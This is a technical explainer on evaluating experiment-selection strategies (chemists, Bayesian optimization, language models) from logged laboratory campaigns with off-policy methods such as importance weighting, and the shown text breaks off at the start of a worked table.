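# Evaluating experiment selectors from logged campaigns: why off-policy methods struggle and what can be done

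## What is evaluated when a selector is judged from past campaigns

An experiment selector is a person or program that uses the results so far to choose the next experiment. Examples are a chemist tuning a reaction at the bench and the software that picks experiments for machines to run in a self-driving lab. Selectors work in campaigns, each a sequence of experiments run towards one goal under a fixed budget. Many laboratories keep logs of their campaigns.

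When someone proposes a new selector, the laboratory would like to learn from its logs of past campaigns whether the new selector would have done better than the old one, without paying for new experiments. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers call this off-policy evaluation, where "policy" means a rule for choosing. The logging selector is the one that made the choices in the log, and the target selector is the one being evaluated. Agarwal and Kakade (2019), in *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*, describe the question as a counterfactual about what would have happened if the target selector had made the choices when the data were collected. The answer can also serve as a forecast only if the conditions of the work stay the same.

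### Choosing, measuring and updating

Every campaign repeats the same steps. The selector picks an experiment based on the history, which consists of all experiments and outcomes so far. The laboratory runs the experiment, the result becomes part of the history, and the selector picks again until the budget runs out.

Suppose first that the selector is a chemist. She chooses the next experiment by reading the table of yields, remembering a similar coupling from an earlier project, and avoiding a ligand that gave her trouble. The log records what she ran, but rarely what else she considered or how close the decision was.

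Suppose the selector uses Bayesian optimization, the most common method of this kind. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes the method's two parts. The first is a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that uses the results so far to predict a normal distribution over the outcome of each candidate experiment $x$. This distribution has a mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ that grows with distance from the points already measured. The second part is an acquisition function, which turns each prediction into a score. The selector then runs the experiment with the highest score.

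The most widely used acquisition function is expected improvement. In words, it is the average amount by which the candidate would beat the best result so far, counting a candidate that falls short as an improvement of zero. With $y^*$ for the best result so far and $f(x)$ for the true outcome at $x$,

$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = E\big[\max(0,\, f(x)-y^*)\big] = (\mu(x)-y^*)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma(x)\,\varphi(z), \qquad z=\frac{\mu(x)-y^*}{\sigma(x)},$$

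where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal. (The closed form on the right follows Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, who tested five large language models as selectors against programs of this type.) Say the best yield so far is 70 per cent. One candidate has a predicted mean of 72 and a standard deviation of 2, and its expected improvement comes to about 2.2 points. Another has a predicted mean of only 65 but a standard deviation of 15, and it scores about 3.8. The program runs the second, since a long shot with a wide spread can be worth more than a safe small gain.

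Frazier derives the formula for measurements without noise. With noise, the highest reading may be high only by chance, so *A Corrected Expected Improvement Acquisition Function Under Noisy Observations* (2023) defines the "best so far" as the highest predicted mean among the points already tried.

In *Bayesian Reaction Optimization as A Tool for Chemical Synthesis*, Shields, Stevens and colleagues measured the yield of a palladium-catalysed reaction under 1,728 combinations of base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature. They then turned the table into a web game to compare people with a program. Fifty chemists and engineers from industry and universities chose five experiments per round, for up to 20 rounds, and saw the real yields. A program that used expected improvement played the same game, starting from five random experiments. Which side did better depends on the question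 being asked, so the results come up several times below.

### The notation

Write $D_t$ for the history after $t$ experiments, that is, the pairs $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_t,y_t)$. A selector $\pi$ is a rule that turns a history into probabilities for the next experiment, and the laboratory supplies the outcome:

$$x_{t+1}\sim\pi(\cdot\mid D_t), \qquad y_{t+1}=f(x_{t+1})+\text{noise}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the true response, for instance the yield that condition $x$ gives on average. A program that always runs its top scorer puts probability 1 on one experiment and 0 on all the others (leaving ties aside). After $T$ experiments the budget is spent, and a utility $U(D_T)$ gives the finished campaign a score. The value of the selector is its average score,

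$$V(\pi)=E\big[U(D_T)\big],$$

where the average runs over the measurement noise and over any randomness in the selector's own choices. With $\pi_0$ for the logging selector and $\pi_1$ for the target selector, the evaluator wants $V(\pi_1)$, or the difference $V(\pi_1)-V(\pi_0)$, and has only histories that $\pi_0$ produced.

### A single choice, with numbers

The standard tools are easiest to explain with a budget of one experiment, because there is no history to account for. Suppose there are three reaction conditions, A, B and C, and no noise. A yields 50 per cent and B yields 70. The logging selector picks A with probability 0.8, B with probability 0.2, and never picks C. These probabilities are its propensities. The target selector would pick A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7.

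Ten laboratories each run the logging selector once, and in the event eight run A and two run B. The average yield in the log is 54. That is a fair estimate for the logging selector and a poor one for the target, which favours B. The remedy is to give each record an importance weight, the target's probability of the choice divided by the logger's. A record of A gets 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and a record of B gets 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. The weighted average is then

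$$\frac{8\times0.375\times50+2\times3.5\times70}{10}=64,$$

which is exactly the target's value, 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 70. Agarwal and Kakade prove that this estimator, inverse propensity scoring, is right on average whatever the yields happen to be.

The estimate is right on average, but in a small log it can be wrong most of the time. If only one of the ten laboratories had drawn B, the estimate would have been 41, and if three had, it would have been 87. Both splits are nearly as likely as the convenient one. The estimate varies this much because the weight of 3.5 makes a few records stand in for many, and the variance grows roughly with the square of such weights.

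The other requirement is overlap, which means that every choice the target selector might make must have had a positive propensity. If the target instead picks B half the time and C, which the logger never picks, the other half, its true value is 35 plus half the yield of C. That value could be anywhere between 35 and 85, and more records from this logger will not narrow the range. The formula still returns 35 on average, because it treats C's yield as zero. Agarwal and Kakade make the general point that if the logging and target policies systematically disagree on some fraction of cases, a bias proportional to that fraction is in general unavoidable.

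Everything in this example rests on knowing 0.8 and 0.2, numbers that campaign logs seldom hold.

### Why a campaign is not a pile of single choices

The textbook theory assumes a log of many records, each drawn independently under one fixed logging policy. A campaign differs from this in one way that helps evaluation and another that harms it considerably.

Evaluation is easier because an experiment's outcome normally depends on that experiment alone. A reaction at 100 degrees in a given solvent gives the same yield, up to noise, whether the chemist ran it second or nineteenth, and whatever her reasons for choosing it. In medicine, by contrast, a drug given on Monday changes the patient who receives the next drug on Tuesday. A logged yield is therefore good evidence about that condition for any selector that might run it. Exceptions include a batch of reagent that degrades over the weeks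 or an instrument that drifts, and an evaluator should ask about them.

Judging a selector from past campaigns is difficult because each choice depends on every earlier outcome. Suppose a slight difference in noise makes a program's second measurement 61 instead of 58. The model changes, a different candidate gets the top score, and the program runs a different third experiment. That result changes the model again, so two campaigns by the same program on the same reaction can have little in common by the tenth step. Two different selectors can diverge at the first step, after which the log shows the logging selector's choices given a history that the target selector would never have had. The importance weight for a campaign must therefore compare the probabilities of whole sequences of choices under the two selectors.

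A log of 20 experiments therefore holds 20 observations of $f$ but only one of the selector, because each finished campaign yields one draw of the utility $U(D_T)$. Researchers who can rerun campaigns on tables of completed measurements do so many times. Akke and colleagues repeated each language-model condition 15 times, by which point they judged that the mean and variance had settled, and ran the statistical programs 75 times for precision. Physical campaigns are rarely repeated this often. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, count a study as an experimental benchmark if it completes at least two independent physical campaigns, one for the algorithm and one for a reference strategy. They rate such studies as the most informative kind, with good reason, since physical campaigns capture variation that a table cannot. However, a study that meets only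 this minimum has one observation of each selector.

Human loggers also raise the question of who the selector is. In the game that Shields and colleagues ran, 50 players with different training produced 50 different paths. A log of one chemist's campaign is much weaker evidence about chemists in general than about that chemist on that occasion.

A log that covers the possibilities thoroughly does not necessarily make up for all this. In *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, Jajoo (2026) constructs pairs of decision problems in which the logging policy visits every hidden state often and tries every action often enough, and the evaluator has full descriptions of both candidate problems. Estimating the value of a known target policy to within 1/8 still takes a number of logged episodes that grows as $(3/2)^H$ with the number of steps $H$. At 20 steps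 that factor is above 3,300. The logging policy is simple, with a memory of three states. The result depends on actions that change a hidden state. Actions do not do this in a reaction with a stable yield surface, so the result does not transfer directly to the ordinary campaign, but it is a warning for laboratories where one run affects the next, as with an ageing catalyst bed.

### What the evaluator may be asking

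"Is the new selector better?" can mean several things, and a log may bear on one of them while being nearly useless for another.

What is evaluated depends first on whether the selector keeps learning during use. A laboratory might fit a model to last year's data, freeze it, and let it propose conditions for each new substrate. This is a fixed rule, because results that arrive during use do not alter it, and each proposal can count as a separate choice. Textbook off-policy evaluation scores rules like this. If a program instead refits its model after every experiment, its tenth choice depends on nine earlier results, most of which it would have gathered through its own choices. Where those choices differ from the logger's, the log does not contain their results. Freezing the learner at some point and scoring the frozen rule is a legitimate calculation, but it evaluates a fixed rule rather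 than the program that keeps learning, a mismatch that Alves, Laurentino and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments*.

The evaluator should also decide whether to judge a selector's next choice or its whole campaign. The next choice is far easier to judge, so people are tempted to stop there, but doing so can rank the better selector below the worse one. Frazier notes that expected improvement is optimal, given the model, when exactly one experiment remains, but not obviously so when more remain. Suppose two experiments remain and the best yield so far is 70. One of four untested solvents would give 90 and the other three would give 30, but the model can't distinguish them. A scouting run can never yield more than 60, but its result identifies the right solvent. Expected improvement gives the scouting run a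 score of zero, so a selector that uses it tests two solvents and ends with an average best yield of 80. A selector that scouts first ends with 90 every time, even though its first choice has an expected improvement of zero.

The reaction game is a real example of better early choices having little effect on the final result. After the first round the chemists were ahead of the program on average (p = 0.0035), unsurprisingly, since the program's first five experiments were random. Shields and colleagues then restarted the program from the chemists' opening choices. This improved its start but changed little afterwards, and the two versions differed significantly only in rounds 1, 8 and 9.

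Finally, the evaluator may care about the same task again or about new tasks. $V(\pi)$, as defined above, holds $f$ fixed, so it concerns this reaction. A laboratory buying software usually cares about reactions it has not tried yet, so the average must also run over a range of tasks. *MADE* (2026), a set of simulated environments for materials discovery, similarly averages its results over many episodes and over chemical systems of different sizes. The number of tasks then limits the precision, however many campaigns the evaluator runs on each. Akke and colleagues treat their seven datasets as the effective sample, although they ran well over a thousand campaigns.

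Their results show how much the tasks matter. When the prompt named the chemicals, language models beat the best statistical program on two of the seven datasets and fell short on the rest, and no configuration decisively beat the average statistical baseline overall. *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (MacKnight, Regio and colleagues, 2025) reports that frontier models matched or exceeded Bayesian optimization on all five of its single-objective reaction datasets. The two studies also used different models, baselines and scoring, so the difference in results cannot be attributed to the tasks alone. Still, an evaluator with a log from one reaction would be unwise to generalize from it, whether the language model or the statistical method did better.

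A selector trained on the literature may have memorized the results of old tasks. If so, it will score well on them, but that score won't predict its performance on a new task. Akke and colleagues dropped an eighth dataset, on perovskites, from their main results because the models showed strong signs of having memorized it.

### How the utility can reverse a ranking

The value $V(\pi)$ depends on $U$, which reasonable people choose differently. *Computational catalyst discovery* (2021) distinguishes sequential methods that aim for an accurate model of the whole search space from those that aim to maximize one objective. Some people who want the maximum care about the best result after a fixed number of experiments, and others care about how soon a result is good enough. Consider three invented selectors, each with a typical campaign of 20 experiments on the same 100 conditions.

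| Selector | Best yield after 20 experiments | Experiments needed to reach 80% | Average error when predicting the unmeasured conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 84% | 4 | 14 points |
| Q | 93% | 15 | 9 points |
| R | 78% | not reached | 5 points |

Selector P finds a decent condition quickly and then tests similar ones. Q explores for longer and reaches a higher yield. R spreads its experiments evenly and finds no outstanding condition, but its data give the best overall picture of the reaction. Each selector ranks first in one column of the table. With a budget of ten experiments, P would also have beaten Q on best yield, provided Q was still below 80 at that point, as the table implies.

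Self-driving labs commonly report two of these quantities as ratios to a reference campaign. Adesiji and colleagues use "acceleration factor" for the number of experiments the reference needs to reach a given performance, divided by the number the selector needs. They use "enhancement factor" for the selector's best result after $n$ experiments, divided by the reference's. With Q as the reference, P has an acceleration factor of 15/4 = 3.75 at a yield of 80 and an enhancement factor of 84/93 = 0.90 after 20 experiments. A report could therefore accurately describe P as either almost four times as fast as Q or ten per cent worse.

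The enhancement factor also has a ceiling that doesn't depend on the selector. Against random sampling, it cannot exceed the best value in the space divided by the median value, so if a reaction's best yield is 95 and its median is 50, a perfect selector scores 1.9. In a survey of published benchmarks, the median acceleration factor was 6, while enhancement factors varied by more than two orders of magnitude.

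Simulated campaigns on real materials data support this. *Quantifying the performance of machine learning models in materials discovery* (2022) found that a model's accuracy did not reliably indicate how well it could find high-performing materials, and that no single acquisition function was necessarily best in all cases, though expected improvement seemed a robust default. *Citrine Informatics* (2026), which summarizes that work, reports that success depended on whether the goal was the top 1 or the top 10 per cent of materials, whether one good material was enough, whether the acquisition function accounted for uncertainty, and how many rounds the campaign allowed. Akke and colleagues scored their campaigns by both the best result so far and the share of the top 2 per cent of candidates found, and the two scores did not always agree.

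In the reaction game, changing only the budget reverses the ranking. The chemists led after the first round, but the program was ahead on average after the fifth. By the end, 28 of the 50 players had come within 1 per cent of the maximum yield, while every run of the program had reached it. But many players had stopped early, often because they believed they had found the optimum, and a utility defined at round 20 can't be computed for a campaign that ended at round 8. Shields and colleagues tried two extreme assumptions about these players. If they would have found nothing better, the program wins from round five on. If they would have reached 100 per cent yield in the next round, the two average curves do not differ significantly. Shields and colleagues regard both assumptions as unrealistic, and the truth lies somewhere between. The program's advantage is probably real, but its size depends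 on how unfinished campaigns are scored, and the game had no stated rule for that.

An evaluator should therefore fix $U$, the budget, and the treatment of early stopping before opening the log. Otherwise, the evaluator could choose settings that make a particular selector win.

### A running example

In the invented example used from here on, a laboratory has 100 possible conditions for a reaction. A campaign consists of 20 experiments, and a selector may repeat a condition. The utility $U(D_{20})$ is the best yield measured. Five of the 100 conditions yield at least 80 per cent, but the evaluator does not know this.

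The log holds one campaign, in which the logging selector ran 20 distinct conditions, including four of the five good ones. The other 80 conditions, including the fifth good one, have no measurements. The evaluator must estimate $V(\pi_1)$, the best yield that a new selector would reach on average if it also ran 20 experiments.

A selector that picks conditions at random, with repeats allowed, would find at least one good condition in about 64 per cent of campaigns. A random set of twenty distinct conditions would include four or more good ones only about once in 190 sets. The logging selector probably relied on something better than chance, such as chemical knowledge or a decent model, but an evaluator cannot tell from a single campaign how much of its success would recur.

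## Checking how the logged experiments were chosen

Before using importance weights, the evaluator must establish the logging selector's propensities by finding out how each experiment got into the log. This requires reading files and asking the people who ran the campaign.

### Auditing the log

The audit starts with who or what made each choice, and often more than one party did. A program proposes a condition, and a chemist swaps the solvent because the bottle is empty. The log may hold only the experiment that came out at the end, in which case the logging selector is the program and the chemist together. If the program proposes $x'$ with probability $q(x'\mid D_t)$, and the laboratory then runs $x$ with probability $r(x\mid x',D_t)$, the propensity is

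$$\pi_0(x\mid D_t)=\sum_{x'} q(x'\mid D_t)\,r(x\mid x',D_t).$$

Suppose the program always proposes condition A after a certain history and the chemist replaces it with B one time in five. The propensities are then 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, although the code alone would give 1 and 0. Online advertising has the same problem on a larger scale. *Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, reports that propensities in that setting are typically neither logged nor well defined. Unlogged steps such as caching and audience targeting alter the ranking model's output, and the production policies change over time.

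The evaluator should next find out which software version ran at each step and with which settings. An update during the campaigns can change a default setting, in which case the log contains choices from two different selectors with the same name.

The candidate list also needs checking. *Highly parallel optimisation of chemical reactions through automation and machine intelligence* (Sin, Chau and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that chooses reactions for 96-well plates. A chemist first lists plausible reagents, solvents and temperatures. The software then combines them and removes combinations that are impractical, such as a temperature above the solvent's boiling point, or unsafe, such as sodium hydride with the solvent DMSO. For one nickel-catalysed reaction, the search space contained 88,000 conditions. Any condition outside it had a propensity of zero, and a different chemist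 might have drawn up a different list. The chemist could also change the balance between exploring and exploiting from one round to the next, so the evaluator needs to know when that happened.

Overrides and failures are harder to trace. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign in which an AI agent chose which of 28 wells on a plate to measure, under a limit of 20 injections. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for measurements of every well and raised the limit to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change was entered in the campaign record outside the approval workflow. From then on the agent chose the order of the wells and which ones to repeat, but could not skip any. Eleven other injections had taken place before the approval. Two wells gave no usable data, probably because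 the sample transfer had failed.

An evaluator who had only the results table would see 26 measured wells and might credit the agent with the thorough coverage. Liu and colleagues could reconstruct what happened because their system stores versioned plans, every tool call with its result, and a ledger entry for each well.

The log should include failed runs as choices without outcomes. If thick slurries block a needle more often than clear solutions do, deleting the blocked runs leaves slurries underrepresented in the data. It also removes part of the history that later choices depended on.

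### When a program made the choices

Given the same history, a plain maximizer always runs the same top scorer, so its propensities are all 1 or 0. The evaluator then knows them exactly, but they are of little use. Wherever the target selector would have chosen differently, its choice had no chance of entering the log, and overlap fails. (A series of different deterministic loggers can sometimes stand in for a random one, as a later section explains.)

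Most real programs contain some randomness, often at the start, before there are results to fit a model to. The program in the reaction game of Shields and colleagues began with five random experiments out of 1,728. If it drew them uniformly, each condition had about a 0.3 per cent chance of being among the five. For their first plate, Sin and colleagues used Sobol sampling, which spreads points evenly over the space. A Sobol sequence is fixed unless the software scrambles it with a random seed, so an evaluator would have to check whether it did.

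Thompson sampling adds randomness at every step. The program draws one possible yield surface at random from its model and runs the experiment that is best on that surface. A candidate's propensity therefore equals the model's probability that it is the best. Of the two candidates used earlier to illustrate expected improvement, one has a predicted yield of 72 with a standard deviation of 2, and the other has a predicted yield of 65 with a standard deviation of 15. Expected improvement always picks the second. If the model treats the two yields as independent, Thompson sampling picks the second about 32 per cent of the time and the first otherwise, so both have a real chance of appearing in the log.

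Thompson sampling logs are most useful when the program saves its selection probabilities as it runs. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (2020) describes such a log from online recommendation. Two policies collected the data, one choosing uniformly at random and the other using Thompson sampling. Each of the roughly 26 million records includes the probability that the policy in use would recommend that item in that position.

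Random restarts are a less helpful source of randomness. When settings such as temperature vary continuously, a program can't score every candidate, so it has to search for the highest point of the acquisition function. The standard routine in BoTorch, a software library for Bayesian optimization, scatters many points over the space and randomly draws some as starting points, favouring those with high scores. It then climbs from each to a nearby peak and returns the highest peak it found. A different seed may lead to a different peak, but this only spreads the probability over a few high-scoring places. With enough restarts, the same peak wins nearly every time, and the propensities are again almost 1 and 0. If BoTorch's optional time limit for the search is switched on, the choice can also depend on how busy the computer was. For a finite list of candidates, BoTorch has a separate routine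 that scores them all and needs no restarts.

Ties matter mostly early in a campaign, when a model with little data may give many candidates the same score. Some programs break ties at random. Others take the first tied candidate in the list, so the evaluator also needs the list's order.

When experiments are chosen in batches, the whole batch counts as one choice. A program that fills a 96-well plate picks all 96 experiments from the results of earlier plates, so the evaluator must not compute the propensity of well 40 as if the first 39 yields were known. The picks within a plate also depend on each other. Sin and colleagues allowed only two temperatures per plate because of their heating equipment, so once the program had picked two, a candidate at a third temperature had no chance of being added to that plate, however high its score.

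If the laboratory saved enough information, the evaluator can estimate the propensities by rerunning the code. For each step, the evaluator loads the history as it stood at the time, restores the software version, settings and candidate list, and runs the selector many times with fresh random seeds. The share of runs that pick the logged experiment is an estimate of its propensity. A run with the original seed should reproduce the logged choice. If it doesn't, the likely causes are an override, a different software version, or a yield that somebody corrected afterwards.

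Small propensities take many runs to estimate. A choice with a true probability of 0.001 turns up about 10 times in 10,000 runs, give or take 3, and the resulting error of about 30 per cent in the estimated propensity carries over to the weight. Seeds also need checking, because many scripts fix them so that others can reproduce the results. Every campaign then opens with the same "random" design, so twenty campaigns provide no more information about other opening designs than one does.

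If the selector was a language model, like those Akke and colleagues tested, rerunning it may be impossible because the provider has withdrawn the version that made the choices.

### When a chemist made the choices

Nobody can rerun a chemist on last year's history. Analysts instead fit a propensity model to her past choices. For each decision the analyst lists the candidates she could have picked and describes each by a set of features $\phi(x,D_t)$, such as its cost, how often her group has used it, and how closely it resembles the best result so far. A common form for the probability is

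$$\hat\pi_0(x\mid D_t)=\frac{\exp\big(\theta^\top\phi(x,D_t)\big)}{\sum_{x'}\exp\big(\theta^\top\phi(x',D_t)\big)},$$

where the sum runs over the candidates and the analyst chooses the coefficients $\theta$ that make the logged choices as probable as possible.

Suppose the fitted model gives one ligand a probability of 0.3 at every decision. The chemist may have chosen haphazardly, so that with the same information she would pick that ligand three times in ten. Or she may have used it whenever the substrate (the starting molecule) contained a particular ring, as three substrates in ten do. In that case her propensities were always 1 or 0, and the model gives 0.3 only because the analyst doesn't know her rule. Testing the model on further choices won't distinguish the two cases, because she uses the ligand 30 per cent of the time in both.

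This does little harm if the unrecorded reason is unrelated to the yield, such as when she takes whichever bottle is at the front of the shelf. It can do great harm if the reason also predicts the yield, which is called confounding. In an invented log of 100 reactions, half the substrates are easy and half are hard. The chemist can tell which are hard from their structure, but the log doesn't record this. She mostly saves the special catalyst for hard substrates.

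| Substrate | Runs with standard catalyst | Average yield | Runs with special catalyst | Average yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 45 | 80% | 5 | 90% |
| Hard | 5 | 30% | 45 | 50% |

The special catalyst is better on both kinds of substrate. Over this mix, a selector that always used it would average 70 per cent, and one that always used the standard catalyst would average 55. The log has no column for difficulty, so the analyst sees that the chemist used each catalyst 50 times and sets both propensities to 0.5. Every record then gets a weight of 2, and the estimates are 54 for the special catalyst and 75 for the standard one. This reverses the ranking, and ten thousand more records of the same kind would not correct it. With the true propensities, which are 0.1 or 0.9 depending on the substrate, the same formula gives the correct averages of 70 and 55.

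An evaluator who suspects a hidden reason behind the chemist's choices can calculate how much it could change the estimates. If the evaluator assumes only that every true propensity was between 0.1 and 0.9, each weight can range from 1.1 to 10. Trying all such weights, and dividing each weighted sum of results by the total weight, gives a range of about 50 to 70 for the special catalyst and 55 to 79 for the standard one. These ranges overlap, so the evaluator can't tell from the log which catalyst is better. The limits of 0.1 and 0.9 have to come from knowledge of how the chemist works, because they can't be determined from the log.

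In *Which Reaction Conditions Work on Drug-Like Molecules?*, Ahlbrecht, Lutz and colleagues (2026) analysed 66,000 reactions from a screening laboratory at the drug company Roche. Most of the transformations were sent there because a chemist's first attempts had failed. The team warns that reagents it tried only after other options had failed may score lower for that reason. One popular ligand, SPhos, did well on some substrates and poorly on others, apparently depending on whether the aryl halide contained a five-membered or a six-membered ring. The team's substrate categories did not distinguish between the two. The public data omit the substrate structures, so an outside evaluator would have little chance of finding an explanation like this.

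An evaluator should be wary of one comparison in the same data. The median score, measured in standard deviations above the mean, was 1.36 for one form of the SPhos catalyst and only 0.55 for another. But the first figure came from just two transformations, and the laboratory never ran the two forms side by side on the same transformation. Ahlbrecht and colleagues rightly decline to draw a general conclusion from the comparison.

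### How narrow human choices are

Even a perfect propensity model would not help with experiments that chemists never run. *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (Jia, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) gives the best evidence of how many such experiments there are. The group studied metal oxide crystals that chemists grow in hot water with an amine, a type of organic molecule. A public database held 5,010 such structures, made with 415 amines. Seventy of the amines, or 17 per cent, appeared in 79 per cent of the structures. The group's own notebooks recorded 557 reactions, including failures, that three students had run over three years. Almost all of these reactions were at pH 8.

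The group tested whether popular amines work better than others. They bought 27 popular amines and 28 that were rare or missing from the database, with no significant difference in price between the two sets. They ran about ten reactions with each amine, drawing the pH and the amount of amine at random from distributions that peaked at the values in the literature. The students who ran and scored the reactions did not know which amines were popular. At least one good crystal formed for 17 of the 27 popular amines and for 21 of the other 28 (p = 0.26).

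The test included so few amines that it can't rule out that the popular ones are better by perhaps ten percentage points, but an advantage of that size would hardly explain such a lopsided database. The pH result is more directly relevant to a campaign log. Higher pH improved the odds of success, but reactions succeeded over a wide range, and notebooks that contain only reactions at pH 8 provide almost no information for evaluating a selector that would try pH 4.

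Jia and colleagues also trained two models to predict success, one on 467 human-chosen reactions and one on 370 random ones. On 110 new reactions, the model trained on human-chosen reactions was right 69 per cent of the time, and the one trained on random reactions 79 per cent. The new reactions were random too, which probably favoured the second model. But only 41 of them succeeded, so always predicting failure would have been right 63 per cent of the time, and the model trained on human-chosen reactions did only slightly better than that.

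There is similar evidence from organic chemistry. Beker, Roszak and colleagues (2022) used more than 10,000 published examples of one common coupling reaction, but their models could not usefully predict the best conditions, even when the choice was only among solvents and bases. Their title, *Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends*, suggests that a model fitted to such records may mostly learn what chemists tend to use. Such a model would be reasonable for estimating propensities but would predict yields poorly. At Roche, the most-used ligand for one class of amines ranked only eighth by performance, though the confounding described above could partly explain this.

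Published data have a further problem because chemists choose which results to report as well as which experiments to run. *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Boser, Spies and Glorius, 2026) calls the preference for familiar reagents "selection bias" and the omission of failed reactions "reporting bias". Databases can add to reporting bias. *Enhancing chemical synthesis* notes that Reaxys, a large commercial reaction database, typically keeps only the highest-yielding condition from a publication. An evaluator who treats such entries as a campaign log has only the best condition from each campaign and none of the experiments that led to it.

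Boser and colleagues try to reconstruct the missing failures. Their method rests on an assumption about which working reactions get into print. With $y=1$ for a reaction that works and $s=1$ for one that somebody reported,

$$p(s=1\mid x,\,y=1)=p(s=1\mid y=1).$$

The method assumes that every reaction that works has the same chance of being reported, whatever its reagents. The group tested the method by hiding results in datasets where all the outcomes were known. In one dataset, 91 per cent of the reactions that the method labelled as failures had failed. However, the test simulated only reporting bias. The amine results suggest that a working reaction is much more likely to appear in a database if its reagents are popular, in which case the assumption would be false.

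### What an absent experiment may mean

In the running example, 80 of the 100 conditions have no measurement. They all look the same in the log, but the evaluator should handle each one according to why nobody ran it.

| Why nobody ran it | Example | What the evaluator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Sodium hydride with DMSO | Remove it from the target selector's candidates |
| Infeasible | Temperature above the solvent's boiling point | Remove it |
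| Too costly | A ligand that works well at a high price | Keep it, and subtract the cost in the utility |
| Out of stock | A base on back order that month | Keep it only if the target selector would have had it |
| Never thought of | pH 4 when everyone uses pH 8 | Keep it, and treat its yield as unknown |

Two of these can occur in the same notebook. The random reactions of Jia and colleagues stopped just below pH 8.5, leaving a gap above it, because the chemistry needs the amine to carry an extra proton and it would not do so in basic solution. The gap below pH 8 was mostly due to habit. An evaluator could not tell the two gaps apart from a plot of the logged pH values and would have to ask a chemist.

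Cost also leaves gaps. In the Roche data, the laboratory used the top-ranked ligand for one class of coupling relatively rarely because of its price. Ahlbrecht and colleagues add that poor availability at scale or difficult purification of the product can keep an otherwise better reagent off a plate, and that newly bought reagents have few records because they are new.

If the log records only yield, an evaluation can reward a selector for proposing experiments that chemists rightly refused to run. Suppose a chemist ran a reaction at 40, 60 and 80 degrees, got yields of 55, 65 and 75 per cent, and stopped there because the reagent can decompose violently at higher temperatures. A straight line through her results predicts 95 per cent at 120 degrees, so a target selector that proposes 120 degrees would score well above her. More yield data from the safe range would only make the line look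 more reliable. If the log also records the refusal and its reason, the evaluator can exclude the condition or penalise it heavily in $U$.

### The fields a usable log needs

Most of these problems are cheap to prevent while a campaign is running and expensive or impossible to repair later. For every choice, including those that led to a failed run, the log should hold:

- the campaign, the step and the batch, with the date and time;
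- the goal, the budget and the rule for stopping, as they stood before the first experiment, and any later change to them;
- the person or program that made the choice, with the software version, settings and random seed for a program;
- the candidates available at that moment, in order, and the reason for each exclusion;
- the results that the selector had at the time, including any that somebody later corrected;
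- the probability of each candidate, or its score if the program was a plain maximizer;
- the experiment that the selector proposed and the one that the laboratory ran, with the name of whoever changed it and why;
- for a human choice, a line on the reason, written before the result is known;
- the raw outcome, or a note of what failed;
- the cost, the reagent batch and the instrument.

Laboratories that choose experiments partly at random (see the section on new campaigns) should save the selection probabilities of all the candidates. The probability of the chosen experiment is enough to compute its importance weight, but to check overlap, the evaluator also needs the probabilities of the experiments that the target selector would have preferred, which the laboratory may never have run.

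## Importance weighting over a whole campaign

With usable propensities, the evaluator can compute one importance weight for each logged campaign, rather than for a single choice. In *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000) connected such methods in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by acting, to an older statistical technique called importance sampling.

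### Deriving the campaign weight

A finished campaign is a sequence of choices and outcomes. Under a selector $\pi$, its probability is

$$p_\pi(D_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(x_t\mid D_{t-1})\;p(y_t\mid x_t,D_{t-1}),$$

where $D_0$ is the empty history. The factor $\pi$ describes the selector, and the factor $p$ describes the chemistry and the measurement noise. Nobody knows $p$, since knowing it would mean knowing the yields. But it is the same for both selectors, so it cancels when the evaluator divides one probability by the other:

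$$w(D_T)=\frac{p_{\pi_1}(D_T)}{p_{\pi_0}(D_T)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t,\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_1(x_t\mid D_{t-1})}{\pi_0(x_t\mid D_{t-1})}.$$

Multiplying each campaign's utility by its weight then gives the target's value on average, because the logging selector's probability cancels too:

$$E_{\pi_0}\big[w(D_T)\,U(D_T)\big]=\sum_{D_T}p_{\pi_0}(D_T)\,\frac{p_{\pi_1}(D_T)}{p_{\pi_0}(D_T)}\,U(D_T)=V(\pi_1).$$

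With $n$ logged campaigns, the ordinary estimate is the average of $w_iU_i$. The derivation relies on four assumptions:

- The outcome probabilities do not depend on who made the choice. They may depend on earlier experiments, so an ageing catalyst bed does no harm here if the history includes the runs that aged it. The assumption fails if a chemist takes more care over conditions she picked herself.
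- The propensities are the true probabilities given the recorded history. A chemist who acts on something unrecorded that also affects the yield breaks this assumption, as in the example of the special catalyst.
- Overlap holds at every step, for every history that the target selector could reach.
- Nobody used the evaluation campaigns to design or tune the target selector. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, note that without this independence the estimate is no longer right on average.

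The formula also works for a selector that keeps learning. At each step $t$, the evaluator gives the target selector the first $t-1$ logged results and computes the probability that it would make the logged choice $x_t$. If the laboratory runs experiments in plates, each factor is the probability of choosing the whole plate.

A campaign of two experiments is enough to show the arithmetic. Conditions A and B from the earlier example yield 50 and 70 per cent, without noise, and the utility is the best yield after both experiments. The logger picks A with probability 0.8 each time. The target picks A first with probability 0.3. If the first yield is 50 per cent, the target switches to B with probability 0.9, and if the first yield is 70 per cent, it picks each condition with probability 0.5.

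| Campaign | Probability under logger | Probability under target | Weight | Best yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
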